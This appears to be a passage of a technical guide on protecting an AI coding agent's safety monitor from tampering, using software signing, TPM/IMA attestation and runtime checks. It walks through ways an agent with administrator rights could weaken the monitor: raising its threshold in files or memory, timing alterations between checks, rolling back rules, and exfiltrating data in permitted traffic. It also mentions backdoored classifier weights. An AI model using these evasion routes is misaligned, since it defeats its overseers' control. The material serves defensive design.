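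A company choosing an HSM now should look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate that lists the exact model and firmware version. An HSM that signed version 41 under a FIPS 140-2 certificate is no easier to break than it was before 22 September, and its old signatures remain valid.

### Old rules with valid signatures

The signature on version 41 stays valid after the company publishes version 42. An attacker who wants to use the file-sharing site can therefore carry out a rollback attack by sending the server version 41 again with its original manifest and signature, and Verify will succeed.

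To prevent rollback to an older version, the server stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. After installing version 42, it refuses version 41. An agent with administrator rights could defeat this check by changing the stored number to 40, so the number is safer in one of the TPM's monotonic counters, which can only increase. This protection still depends on an unmodified update program to read the counter and reject older versions.

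In a freeze attack, the server still has version 41 and the attacker keeps it from learning about version 42. The attacker answers every update request with the last genuine response from before the release. Comparing versions does not reveal the attack because the version number has not gone down.

The defence is to give each statement an expiry date. Suppose the company signs a fresh statement of the latest version every hour, and each statement is valid for 24 hours. It publishes version 42 at 09:00 on Tuesday. The attacker has saved the last statement that names version 41, signed at 08:00, and keeps sending it to the server. At 08:00 on Wednesday the statement expires, and the server can raise an alarm. By then the attacker has hidden version 42 from the server for 23 hours. A shorter validity period would reduce this delay but cause more false alarms when the signing service has an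 outage.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, acknowledges that someone who controls the network connection can always block an update. This defence is therefore meant to stop the blockage from going unnoticed. The server also needs a reliable clock, because an agent that can set it back can make an expired statement appear valid. A remote verifier should therefore check the installed version against its own clock and its own record of the latest release.

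### Separate keys for separate statements

A key that signs a statement every hour has to be online and work without human approval. If the same key also approved rules, an intruder on that system could sign any rule file. TUF therefore divides the work among four roles, which Uptane, a related standard for vehicles, also uses:

- **Root** keys sign the list of public keys that belong to each role, and can replace or revoke them.
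- **Targets** keys sign the hashes of the files that hosts may install.
- **Snapshot** keys sign a list of the metadata versions that belong together.
- **Timestamp** keys sign the frequent, short-lived statements of the latest snapshot.

The company might keep the root keys offline and require three out of five people to approve their use. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that a quorum of root keys binds the other keys to their roles. The targets key could be kept in an HSM that requires two approvers. Signing with the snapshot and timestamp keys can be automated, because neither key can approve a new rule file.

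To install version 42, the server starts with the timestamp statement, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the current targets file, which contains the hashes of the rules and weights. At each stage the server checks the signatures, version number and expiry date. If different teams sign the rules and the classifier separately, the snapshot prevents an attacker from combining the new rule file with last month's weights. Both files would have valid signatures, but a threshold of 0.80 may be far too high for the old classifier.

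An intruder who steals the timestamp key can prolong a freeze until the other metadata expires, but cannot make the server accept a weakened rule file. With the snapshot key as well, the intruder can mount what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, signing metadata with a very large version number so that the server later rejects genuine updates as rollbacks. The company recovers by using the root keys to replace the stolen ones and resetting the stored versions on each host. Resetting is much harder if the server has already raised a TPM counter to match, so the update program should refuse any large jump in version number.

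Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, calls the regular statements "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a narrow threat. The threat is broader for safety monitors, because an agent that can get more work past version 41 than version 42, or an operator who finds version 42 expensive, benefits from staying on the old rules.

### Short-lived certificates and transparency logs

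HSMs cost money and need careful administration, and many developers of open-source software have neither the budget nor the staff. Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys for them altogether. When a developer or an automated build job wants to sign a file, the process is:

1. The signing program creates a new key pair and proves the signer's identity through an existing login service.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
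3. The program signs the file's digest and submits the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record to which the log operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove them undetected.
4. The program deletes the private key.

The certificate has expired by the time most people check the signature, so the verifier relies on a trusted timestamp showing that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The verifier also checks that the certificate names the expected identity, such as the build job for the company's monitor, because anyone with an account can get a certificate in their own name.

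The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the top of the tree is, in simplified form,

*R* = H(H(*h*₁ || *h*₂) || H(*h*₃ || *h*₄)).

The log operator signs *R*. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ || *h*₂), and the verifier recomputes *R*. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, and a log with about a million entries needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, which exposes an operator who deletes or changes an entry. Outside auditors can also use such logs, as long as they see the same tree as everyone else.

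Sigstore removes the key that an attacker could steal but makes the login account more valuable to an attacker. Someone who takes over the build job's account can sign a weakened rule file in the company's name. The log permanently records the signature, but nobody is alerted to the forgery unless the company watches the log for entries under its own identity.

A public log also reveals when a company releases monitor updates and who signs them. Companies that object to this can run a private log, though outsiders then have less reason to trust it. An HSM is still useful in either case, because the certificate authority and the log have their own long-lived keys.

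### Signing classifier weights

A classifier usually consists of several files, and a signature on the weights alone leaves the others open to tampering. For example, if one file assigns the label "safe" to output 0 and "dangerous" to output 1, swapping the labels reverses the classifier's decisions without changing the weights.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signing all of a model's files together. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged. The signer can use a Sigstore identity, an ordinary key pair or a key with a conventional certificate chain. The verifier hashes the files again and rejects the model if any file has changed or is missing.

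A classifier can have a valid signature even if someone trained it to ignore messages containing a secret phrase. Reviewers can read a changed line in version 42's list of hosts, but to check the classifier's weights they have to rely on tests, which may never include the phrase.

### SolarWinds: malicious code with a genuine signature

SolarWinds sells Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing to the US securities regulator, the company reported that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into Orion updates released between March and June 2020. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers had compromised the build system, and the malicious code was not in the source code repository.

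*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, describes how malware on a build server waited for Orion to compile, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. Engineers who inspected the repository would have found only the clean file. SolarWinds then signed the finished component with its legitimate certificate, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

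The signature correctly established that the update came from SolarWinds. Storing the signing key in an HSM would not have stopped the attack, because the attackers did not need to copy the key. A quorum would probably have failed too if its members had reviewed the source code and approved whatever the build server produced. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020) adds that the signature helped the malicious file run privileged actions and avoid notice.

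SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and the company learned of the attack only on 12 December 2020. Signing helped somewhat with the clean-up. SolarWinds (2021) announced that it would revoke the certificate, which lets other software reject the affected versions. But revocation also affects legitimate files that depend on the certificate. Ramakrishna (2021), SolarWinds' chief executive, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that the company was re-signing all its products with new certificates.

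Ramakrishna called code-signing practices "inadequate" and proposed reproducible builds from several independent pipelines. In a reproducible build, the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file. If two separate servers build the reviewed source, the signing service can refuse to sign unless the hashes of the two files match. An attacker then has to compromise both servers in the same way.

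SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a later system with three parallel environments and a signed record of each build step. SolarWinds says in an accompanying information sheet that no single person has access to all three environments.

Many programs do not compile to identical files each time without considerable work. *Attestable builds* (2025) instead runs the build in a TEE, which can issue signed evidence that a particular file came from a particular snapshot of the source code, though someone still has to read that code.

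For the example server, the rule file is the easiest part to protect because it is plain text, so the approvers can compare the packaged copy with the one they reviewed. The monitor program needs a reproducible or attestable build. The classifier is the hardest to protect because training the same network twice often gives slightly different weights, so a mismatch between two runs may not be due to tampering.

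### CrowdStrike: a faulty rule update from the legitimate vendor

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a monitoring program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel and compares activity on the machine with detection patterns. The company sends new patterns in data files called channel files. CrowdStrike released a faulty channel file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

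CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern defined with 21 input fields, for which the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. When one of the new patterns required a specific value there, the sensor read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

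The company had run a validation program on the file before releasing it, but the validator was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so the file passed.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes how the sensor checks that a channel file is authentic and unaltered. The sensor accepts files only from a server with an expected certificate, compares each file with a SHA-256 hash from CrowdStrike's cloud, and checks the hash again before loading the file. The company does not mention a separate signature on each file. Such a signature might help against an intruder who controlled the cloud servers and could replace both a file and its hash. It would not have prevented the 19 July outage, because CrowdStrike itself would have signed the faulty file.

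A stricter signing policy could have helped indirectly if it had required a test of the new pattern on a real sensor, which would have exposed the fault. Requiring a pass from the validator would not have helped, because the validator passed the faulty pattern. CrowdStrike has since added tests for every new pattern and now releases patterns to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each step. Before the outage, it released new versions of the sensor program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but the patterns had neither safeguard.

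Staged release works well against faults that show up quickly. It would have been weaker against the SolarWinds backdoor, which Microsoft found stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation and shut down if the network looked like a test environment.

It also complicates the defences against old rules. While the company tries version 42 on a few servers, the others still run version 41, so the verifier has to accept both. If version 42 crashes the monitor, the company can't send version 41 again, because servers with rollback protection will reject it. It has to publish the old rules as version 43, and the approvers have to be available to sign them at any hour.

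## Checking the monitor, its rules and its classifier weights when they load

The signature on version 42 of the rule file shows that the company approved it, but not that the example server is using it. The TPM quote described earlier doesn't show which rule file the server is using either, because its measurements stop at the kernel. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, continues the record by hashing files as programs open them and extending a PCR with the results.

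### From the kernel to individual files

*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes the first version of IMA, built at an IBM research centre. The system measured all executable content, from the firmware up to the applications, before a Linux machine ran it. The kernel kept the measurements in an ordered list and reported each one to the TPM, which combined them into a single value. A remote party could then request the list and the TPM's signature on that value. IMA can also measure files that a program only reads, such as the monitor's rule file and classifier weights.

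An administrator selects the files with a policy, a list of rules that each combine an action with one or more conditions. The actions in the Linux kernel documentation (2008) include "measure", "appraise" and "audit", each with an opposite such as "dont_measure". The kernel applies the first matching rule for each kind of action, so exceptions usually come first. According to IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the kernel then handles a file that matches a "measure" rule as follows:

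1. It hashes the file's contents when a program first accesses the file.
2. It appends an entry with the hash and the file name to the IMA log.
3. It extends a PCR, typically PCR 10, with a hash of that entry.

The first entry in the IMA log is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the file record to the boot record. The verifier needs both because an altered kernel could write false entries in the log. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that later extensions of IMA, including versions for containers, still depend on a correct kernel.

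Policies can easily miss the files that matter most to a safety monitor. Keylime is an open-source system that checks IMA logs remotely, and its *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* includes a demonstration policy that measures programs, shared libraries and kernel modules. On the example server, this policy would measure the monitor program but not the rule file or the weights, because the monitor reads those as data. The policy also skips temporary file systems and the file systems that containers use, so it would miss the monitor program too if the company ran the monitor in a container.

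The company could label the rule file and weights with their own type in SELinux, a Linux access-control system, and add one line to the policy:

`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ obj_type=monitor_data_t`

A broader policy would measure every program that runs and every file that the administrator account reads. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) used such a policy. This policy would include files that nobody thought to label, as long as the monitor runs under that account, but the verifier would need reference values for many more files.

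If an agent with administrator rights could load a new policy, it could leave out the line about the monitor's data. The company can prevent this by building a kernel that accepts no further policy after the first custom one.

### The approved rule file and a changed threshold

Keylime runs a small program on the monitored server that collects the IMA log and the TPM's quotes. A registrar on another machine checks that the server's attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, and a verifier checks the log and quotes. Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that, by default, none of these parts checks which machine the TPM is in, so the company has to confirm that itself.

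The company gives the verifier a list of file paths and the approved hashes for each. For `/etc/monitor/rules.conf`, the list contains *r*, the hash of version 42 with its threshold of 0.80. Suppose PCR 10 holds the value Q just before the monitor reads its rules. With the approved file, the check runs like this:

1. The monitor opens the rule file, and the kernel hashes it and gets *r*.
2. The kernel writes a log entry E, containing *r* and the path, and extends PCR 10 to Q₁ = H(Q || H(E)).
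3. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the IMA log and a quote that covers PCR 10.
4. The verifier replays the log, gets Q₁ and finds that it agrees with the quote.
5. The verifier looks up each entry in its list. It finds *r* beside the path of the rule file, and the server passes.

Now suppose the agent changes the threshold to 0.99 and restarts the monitor. The kernel hashes the changed file, gets *r*\*, and writes an entry E\*. If the rest of the log is the same, PCR 10 becomes Q₁\* = H(Q || H(E\*)). The replay still matches the quote, because the log is accurate, but *r*\* is not an approved hash for that path, so Keylime marks the server as failed. A single bad entry is enough to cause this. In Keylime's own demonstration, a machine fails after running one unlisted script, although its other 781 entries are good.

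The agent could try to hide the change by editing the IMA log, but this fails for the same reason as editing the boot log. If the agent restores version 42, E\* stays in the log until the server restarts. The agent can also append a made-up entry, because the TPM does not check which program sends it a measurement. But an extra entry with the approved hash does not remove E\*, so the server still fails the check.

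A program can forge entries, so finding *r* in the log does not prove that the monitor read the approved file. The verifier therefore relies on the log having no unapproved entries, which works only if the policy covers every place from which the monitor could read rules. If the policy skipped a temporary directory and the agent could restart the monitor with a path to a weakened file there, the log would contain no unapproved entry for that file.

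IMA can also fail to record a return to an old version because, to save work, it doesn't log file contents it has already logged. Suppose the server loaded version 41 in the morning and version 42 at noon. If the agent puts version 41 back in the afternoon, IMA adds no entry, and the log stays as it was at noon. The company can build the kernel with an option that makes IMA log repeated contents, or restart the server after each update so that the log starts afresh.

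An attacker could also keep the rule file open for writing and change it after IMA hashes it but before the monitor reads it. IMA logs an integrity violation if it detects that one program has a measured file open for writing while another reads it.

### When the kernel refuses a file

With measurement alone, the monitor loads the weakened rules and uses them until the verifier detects the change. IMA's appraisal mode can stop the monitor from loading them. The kernel checks the file against an approved hash or signature stored in the file's metadata, and returns "permission denied" if the check fails. This happens entirely on the server, without a TPM or a verifier, so appraisal relates to measurement much as secure boot relates to measured boot. The company also has to write the monitor so that it blocks every action when it cannot open its rules, because running with no rules would be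 worse than running with a threshold of 0.99.

A stored hash gives little protection against the coding agent. If the appraisal policy covers writes as well as reads, the kernel updates the stored hash after each permitted edit. This helps with settings that administrators change by hand, but if the agent has permission to edit the rule file, the kernel would automatically approve its edits too. A signature prevents this as long as the private key is not on the server. The company already keeps its signing keys in an HSM.

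Appraisal does not check a file's name. In an example from the IMA documentation, `mv`, the command that moves files, still passes after someone renames it `rm`, the command that deletes them. On the example server, the agent could take a laxer rule file that the company had signed for its test environment and give it the production file's name. The IMA log does include file names, so a verifier that checks each hash against the one expected for its path can catch a misplaced file that appraisal would accept.

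### MITRE's draft framework

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has proposed how organisations could apply these checks to AI systems running in TEEs. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) wrote the proposal, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, with staff of two vendors, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The May 2026 text is a draft for public review that sets requirements but reports no tests of them. It disclaims any endorsement of commercial products, but vendors could benefit from its requirements. For example, its most thorough kernel check calls for a "specialized runtime integrity service".

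The framework divides evidence into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software loaded on them, and the behaviour of that software as it runs. It puts guardrail configuration in the second layer. IMA hashes the files that contain system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when they load, and the verifier compares the hashes with the approved ones. Any mismatch in this layer is a failure, and the organisation immediately withdraws its trust in the machine.

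Some developers write rules directly into the monitor's source code. The framework then relies on the hash of the container image, the package that contains the program and everything it needs to run. It recommends keeping the rules in separate files instead, so that IMA can measure each one. On the example server, an auditor could then see that the threshold was the same before and after a bug fix to the monitor program. If the 0.80 threshold were part of the program, the fix would change the only available hash, and the auditor would have to examine the code to check whether the threshold had changed too. However, a separate file is easier to edit, and IMA won't measure it unless the policy has a rule that covers it.

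The framework also addresses an insider at a tenant, meaning a customer who runs software on someone else's platform. The insider has valid credentials for deploying software, and could change a component and then add its new hash to the list of reference values. To prevent this, the framework divides the list into two tiers. The platform vendor supplies the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the tenant supplies the values for its own applications. If V is the set of components in the vendor's tier, the verifier accepts component *c* with hash *h* only if

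- *c* is in V and the vendor has approved *h*, or
- *c* is not in V and the tenant has approved *h*.

The verifier must be able to tell the two sources apart reliably, for example because each signs with its own key. In the example company, the team that develops the coding agent could be the tenant and the security team could be the platform vendor. If a developer altered the monitor program and approved the new hash, the server would still fail verification, because the developer's approval does not count for that component.

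This works only if the monitor is in a tier that the tenant doesn't control. Under the framework, the tenant approves its own application containers, so it would also control a guardrail packaged inside the application, along with the guardrail's rules. The same insider could then approve a threshold of 0.99. The framework also lets the tenant add external data sources for an AI system to consult, but only within limits set by the platform. A company could treat thresholds the same way by letting the development team lower the 0.80 but not raise it. The verifier or the monitor would then have to read the number itself, because a hash does not show whether a threshold went up or down.

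### Weights that are too large to hash at start-up

The example server's classifier has several million weights, which IMA can hash in well under a second. But some monitors are large language models, and Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 GB. A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second would need 50 seconds to hash a 100 GB file, and the monitor couldn't check its first action until the hashing finished.

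Two Linux features, dm-verity and fs-verity, avoid a separate pass over the file. Both use a hash tree like the one in Sigstore's transparency log, with a single root hash at the top. Typical settings use 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, so each block of hashes covers 128 blocks below it. A 100 GB file has about 24.4 million data blocks. Above them are 190,735 blocks of hashes, then 1,491, then 12, then one. The tree adds about 0.8 GB, and the company has to build it only once for each release.

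When the monitor reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the tree, following the hashes up to the root. If someone has changed the block, the read fails. The kernel can keep verified hashes in memory, so most reads need little more than one new hash. If the monitor loads all its weights, the kernel still has to hash all of them, but it does so during the load. It repeats the check if it fetches a block from the disk again.

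dm-verity protects an entire read-only disk volume with one root hash. The company could put that hash in the kernel's start-up settings and have the bootloader measure them, so the boot record would cover every file on the volume. This suits the monitor program and its libraries, but not a rule file that changes several times a day, since each new version would require a new volume. fs-verity protects single files and makes their contents read-only. An agent with administrator rights could still delete a protected file and put an unprotected one in its place, so another component has to check the root. IMA can do this by recording a digest based on the fs-verity tree instead of an ordinary hash.

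MITRE's framework takes a different approach and verifies large weight files with authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone without the key has changed the data. The company encrypts the weights with a secret key *K*. For chunk *wᵢ* of *n*, the encryption program computes

(*cᵢ*, *tᵢ*) = Enc(*K*, *nonceᵢ*, *wᵢ*, *labelᵢ*),

where *cᵢ* is the encrypted chunk and *tᵢ* is a short tag computed from the chunk and its label. The label is not secret and might read "version 7, chunk *i* of *n*", which prevents an attacker from reordering or dropping chunks unnoticed. Splitting the file is necessary in any case with AES-GCM, a common method of this kind, because it can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation. A company that wants to keep its weights secret has to decrypt them on loading anyway, so the integrity check adds little delay. A key service can refuse to release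 *K* until the server has passed attestation.

Spina and colleagues call the integrity assurance "equivalent" to hashing at boot, which is reasonable if the attacker does not have *K*. However, a matching hash identifies one particular file, and anyone with the reference value can repeat the comparison. A successful decryption shows only that somebody with *K* encrypted the weights. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so an operator who extracted *K* from the server could encrypt altered weights, and the monitor would load them without an error. Last year's weights would also decrypt if the company had used the same key, unless the monitor checked the version in the label.

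A remote verifier doesn't observe the decryption either, so the framework calls for the resulting digest as attestation evidence and, separately, a signed manifest covering the weights and their configuration files. With both, the verifier can tell which weights the server loaded. The encryption then mainly keeps the weights secret and helps detect changes quickly.

### Inputs that IMA does not see

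IMA works on files, but a monitor's decisions can also depend on other things. If the company had written its monitor in Python and started it with the command `python monitor.py`, the kernel would treat Python as the program and `monitor.py` as data. A policy that measured only programs would then record the Python interpreter but not `monitor.py`. Linux developers have added a way for interpreters to request a kernel check of a script before running it, and IMA can measure the script at that point, but each interpreter has to adopt the feature. Until the company's interpreter does, the company needs a policy rule for its scripts like the one for the rule file.

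Some programs generate code as they run. A just-in-time compiler, for instance, translates frequently used parts of a script into machine code. This code exists only in memory, so IMA has no file to hash. For AI systems written in interpreted languages, Spina and colleagues recommend also watching what the program does as it runs, such as which network connections it opens.

If the monitor fetches its rules from a database on another machine, the IMA log will show the approved monitor program but no rules. The measured program can check the rules itself by rejecting any without a valid signature from the company. A verifier that has confirmed the program's hash then knows that the program contained this check when the monitor started.

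Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts. If the monitor allowed a variable such as `MONITOR_THRESHOLD=0.99` to override its rule file, the program, rules and weights would all still match their approved hashes while the monitor used the wrong threshold. The flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had a similar effect. The simplest remedy is to make the monitor ignore environment variables and take every setting from measured files.

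Load-time checking is hardest when the monitor sends each action to a classifier hosted by another company. IMA on the example server can show which program makes the request, but not which weights produce the score. The hosting company could replace the classifier without changing any file on the server. The verifier would need separate evidence from the remote machine, or the company using the monitor would have to run the classifier itself.

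### False alarms and the upkeep of reference values

As with a new kernel, the company has to add the hash of a new rule file to the verifier's list before it installs the file on the servers. If it installs version 42 at 09:00 and adds the hash at 10:00, every server that loads the new rules in between will fail the check. An operating-system update can cause the same problem with hundreds of files at once.

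*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) argues that operating-system updates cause so many false positives that remote integrity monitoring becomes unreliable. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused Keylime to fail machines that nobody had attacked. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker escape IMA-based detection. Generating the reference values dynamically reduced both problems. *PRA-TLS* does not give a false-alarm rate, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own servers.

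The problem has persisted. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, a 2025 talk by Sturmann and Peters, engineers at the Linux vendor Red Hat, lists creating policies and handling system updates among the needs that existing tools do not fully meet.

Software bugs and routine edits to files can cause false alarms, as late reference values do. A Red Hat bug report describes servers with hardware TPMs that failed Keylime's check after running two scripts signed with different keys, although running either script alone caused no failure. The cause was a bug in one version of Keylime. Xu (2025), in a note on a change to Fedora Linux, lists several files that fail the vendor's signature check because their contents can change after installation, including the settings for remote login. The example company's rule file would fail in the same way if an engineer made even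 a sensible correction directly on the server. Engineers therefore have to send every change through the signing process, including urgent ones.

Keylime has a tool that can build the list of approved hashes from a file system, a software repository or an existing IMA log. Copying the hashes from a running server is quick, but the list will then include whatever is on that server, even a rule file that someone has already weakened. Keylime recommends creating the list on a secure machine, ideally one permanently isolated from the internet, and describes its scripts as a starting point. The example company already has a better source in the signed manifest for each release, and the release process could send the manifest's hashes to the verifier before any server downloads the update.

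Removing old values also takes care. A server that loaded version 41 this morning keeps an entry for it in its log until the server restarts. If the company deletes version 41 from the list at noon, a verifier that appraises the whole log each time will fail the server, even though it now uses version 42. A verifier can avoid this by recording which entries it has already accepted and appraising only new ones.

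To reduce false alarms, administrators can tell Keylime to ignore files whose paths match a pattern. This is reasonable for caches and other files that cannot affect the monitor. But the rule directory is also likely to cause frequent alarms, and if an administrator excluded it, the verifier would ignore the entry for the 0.99 threshold. A program can also escape checking if it first runs in an excluded directory and then moves elsewhere on the same file system, because IMA may not log it again under its new path.

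The company can reduce the work by giving the verifier a public key instead of a list of hashes, so that any file with a valid signature passes. This would remove most alarms from operating-system updates if the vendor signs its files. But it would also allow the rule file to be rolled back to version 41, because the old file's signature would still be valid. The example company should probably accept signatures for ordinary system files and require exact hashes for the monitor program, its rules and its weights.

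## Repeating the checks during operation and acting on a failure

IMA hashes the monitor program, its rule file and its classifier weights when they load. The monitor then works from copies in memory, perhaps for weeks. An agent with administrator rights could use a debugger on the server's list of approved programs to change the 0.80 in the monitor's memory to 0.99. The rule file on disk would still be version 42, IMA would log nothing unusual, and the server would keep passing its checks. This check-to-use gap exists because the company relies on a component after the moment the check covers.

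Some attackers would not need administrator rights to exploit the gap. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) describe a filter they built for email passing from a restricted network to a more open one. Separate programs receive, rewrite, filter and export each message according to configuration files, much as the monitor applies its rules to each action. A crafted message could exploit a bug in one of these programs and make it mishandle every later message. A command proposed by a coding agent could do the same to a monitor.

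One remedy is to inspect the running program's memory at intervals, but someone has to write inspection code for that program. Thomas and colleagues instead start new processes for each message, so a corrupted process never handles a second message. The example company could run its rule checks this way, but the classifier would be slower because each new process would have to load the weights.

Restarting the Linux kernel for every message is impractical, so Thomas and colleagues recheck it with the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), a tool that examines the running kernel's code, function pointers and other structures that an intruder would have to alter to stay in control. They report that their attestation reduces performance by about 1.3%.

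### Records and snapshots

Keylime's verifier polls the server at intervals, but the IMA log keeps its entry for a weakened rule file even if the agent restores version 42 six seconds later. With a check every 60 seconds, the verifier detects the change within about a minute. However, according to Keylime, the log does not guarantee the file's current state.

An agent could erase the entry by restarting the server before the next check. A TPM quote includes a restart counter, so the verifier can at least detect the restart and investigate why it happened.

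A memory check such as LKIM takes a snapshot of the kernel and keeps no history, so it misses an alteration that an intruder has already undone.

### The chance of catching a brief alteration

Suppose that memory checks come every *T* seconds and that an alteration lasts *d* seconds, starting at a time unrelated to the schedule. The wait from the start of the alteration to the next check is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The check catches the alteration if this wait is shorter than *d*, so the probability is

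P = min(1, *d*/*T*).

For *d* = 6 and *T* = 60, this gives 10%. Checking every six seconds would make detection certain but require ten times as many checks. If the agent repeats the six-second alteration *n* times, at unrelated moments, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 90% at *n* = 22.

A single missed alteration can still do lasting damage, since six seconds is long enough to upload a password file. Thomas and colleagues also point out that a brief compromise of the kernel can expose secrets, which the attacker keeps even after removing all traces of the attack. They therefore store the key that signs attestation reports in a TPM rather than in ordinary memory.

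The formula does not hold if the agent knows the schedule. The agent can alter the monitor just after one check and restore it just before the next. The monitor is then weakened for most of every minute, with no chance of detection. Thomas and colleagues call an attacker with this ability a "fast attestation-triggered adversary" and do not claim their design withstands one.

Random timing takes away most of this advantage. If the waits between checks follow an exponential distribution with mean *T*, past checks give no clue to when the next will come. The probability of detection is then

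P = 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*),

whenever the alteration starts. A six-second alteration has a 9.5% chance of detection, slightly worse than on a fixed schedule. But for a 54-second alteration timed to fit between two fixed checks, the chance rises from zero to 59%. The drawback is that some gaps are long, with about 5% of them exceeding three minutes.

Random timing does not help if the agent can see the verifier's request arrive and undo the alteration before the measurement starts. An attacker could also exploit the order of the measurements. If LKIM measured the kernel after the monitor was checked, a corrupted kernel could falsify the monitor's measurement and then be restored before LKIM ran. Thomas and colleagues therefore measure the kernel first, so an attacker would have to corrupt it in the short interval before the next measurement.

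### Kernel and process evidence in MITRE's framework

Rechecking running software predates today's AI systems. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe a technique for periodic checks, developed with the research arm of the US National Security Agency. Evidence from such checks forms the third layer of MITRE's draft framework, and Spina and colleagues recommend collecting it every 60 seconds by default. Much of the process evidence comes from eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

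| Evidence | Compared with | Possible meaning of a mismatch on the example server |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the system call table, which points to the kernel functions that programs use | Its hash at boot | An intruder has redirected the function that reads files, and the monitor receives false rules |
| Hash of the interrupt descriptor table, which points to the kernel's handlers for hardware and processor events | Its hash at boot | An intruder has attached hidden code to a handler |
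| Loaded kernel modules | A list of permitted modules | The agent has loaded a driver that can write to the monitor's memory |
| Process starts | A list of permitted programs | The agent has opened an unexpected command shell |
| Outbound network connections | A list of permitted destinations | The agent is sending data around the monitor |
| Each process's pattern of system calls | A learned profile | The monitor has stopped reading the agent's actions |

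The two table hashes are taken only at each poll, so they can miss a change that is reversed before the next one. At the default interval, a change to the system call table that lasts six seconds has a 10% chance of being detected. eBPF can record process starts and connections as they happen.

Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises the company's own product for this runtime layer, so buyers should look for independent tests.

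The framework requires a server's reports to include the current interval. This helps the company judge how old the evidence might be, but it could also help an attacker who reads the reports. The framework also recommends supporting on-demand checks, which a company could trigger at random times.

Spina and colleagues list several ways an attacker could evade these checks. Linux has debugging features that can attach new code to almost any kernel function without changing either table or the module list, so a thorough implementation should list the active attachments too. An attacker who stays within the learned profile causes no mismatch. The checks also don't read the contents of permitted connections, so an agent could hide stolen data in ordinary-looking traffic.

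The framework does not cover attacks that change only a program's data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. This last blind spot is the most serious for a safety monitor, and it includes changing the threshold in the monitor's memory to 0.99. The process evidence might show that the agent started a debugger, if debuggers are not on the permitted list, but it would not show the new threshold.

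Evidence about the kernel also depends on the kernel itself. The current version of LKIM gets its information through eBPF, so an intruder who knew LKIM in detail could make the kernel return false answers. An older version ran in a separate virtual machine with read-only access to the kernel's memory, and Thomas and colleagues recommend returning to that arrangement.

### Control-flow attestation

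Control-flow attestation checks the route that a program takes through its own code. For each branch or function return in the monitor, an analysis tool can list the places where execution may legitimately go next. As *ENOLA* (2025) sets out the procedure, the verifier sends a challenge *c*, and the device runs the program while recording the destinations of its jumps. The device then returns the report

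*R* = (*A*, Sign(*sk*, *A* || *c*)),

where *A* is the record of jumps, a value computed from it, or both. With a full record, the verifier follows the jumps through the program and rejects any that the list does not allow.

Suppose the monitor compares a risk score with the threshold, then jumps to the code that blocks the action or the code that permits it. An attacker who overwrites a return address in memory could send the monitor straight to the permitting code, and the record would contain an impossible jump. Raising the threshold in memory produces no such jump, because an action that scores 0.90 then takes the ordinary route to the permitting code. *OAT* (2018), a system for embedded devices, also checks critical variables between the point where the program sets them and the point where it uses them. If the monitor's developers marked the threshold as critical, a check like this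 should catch the change.

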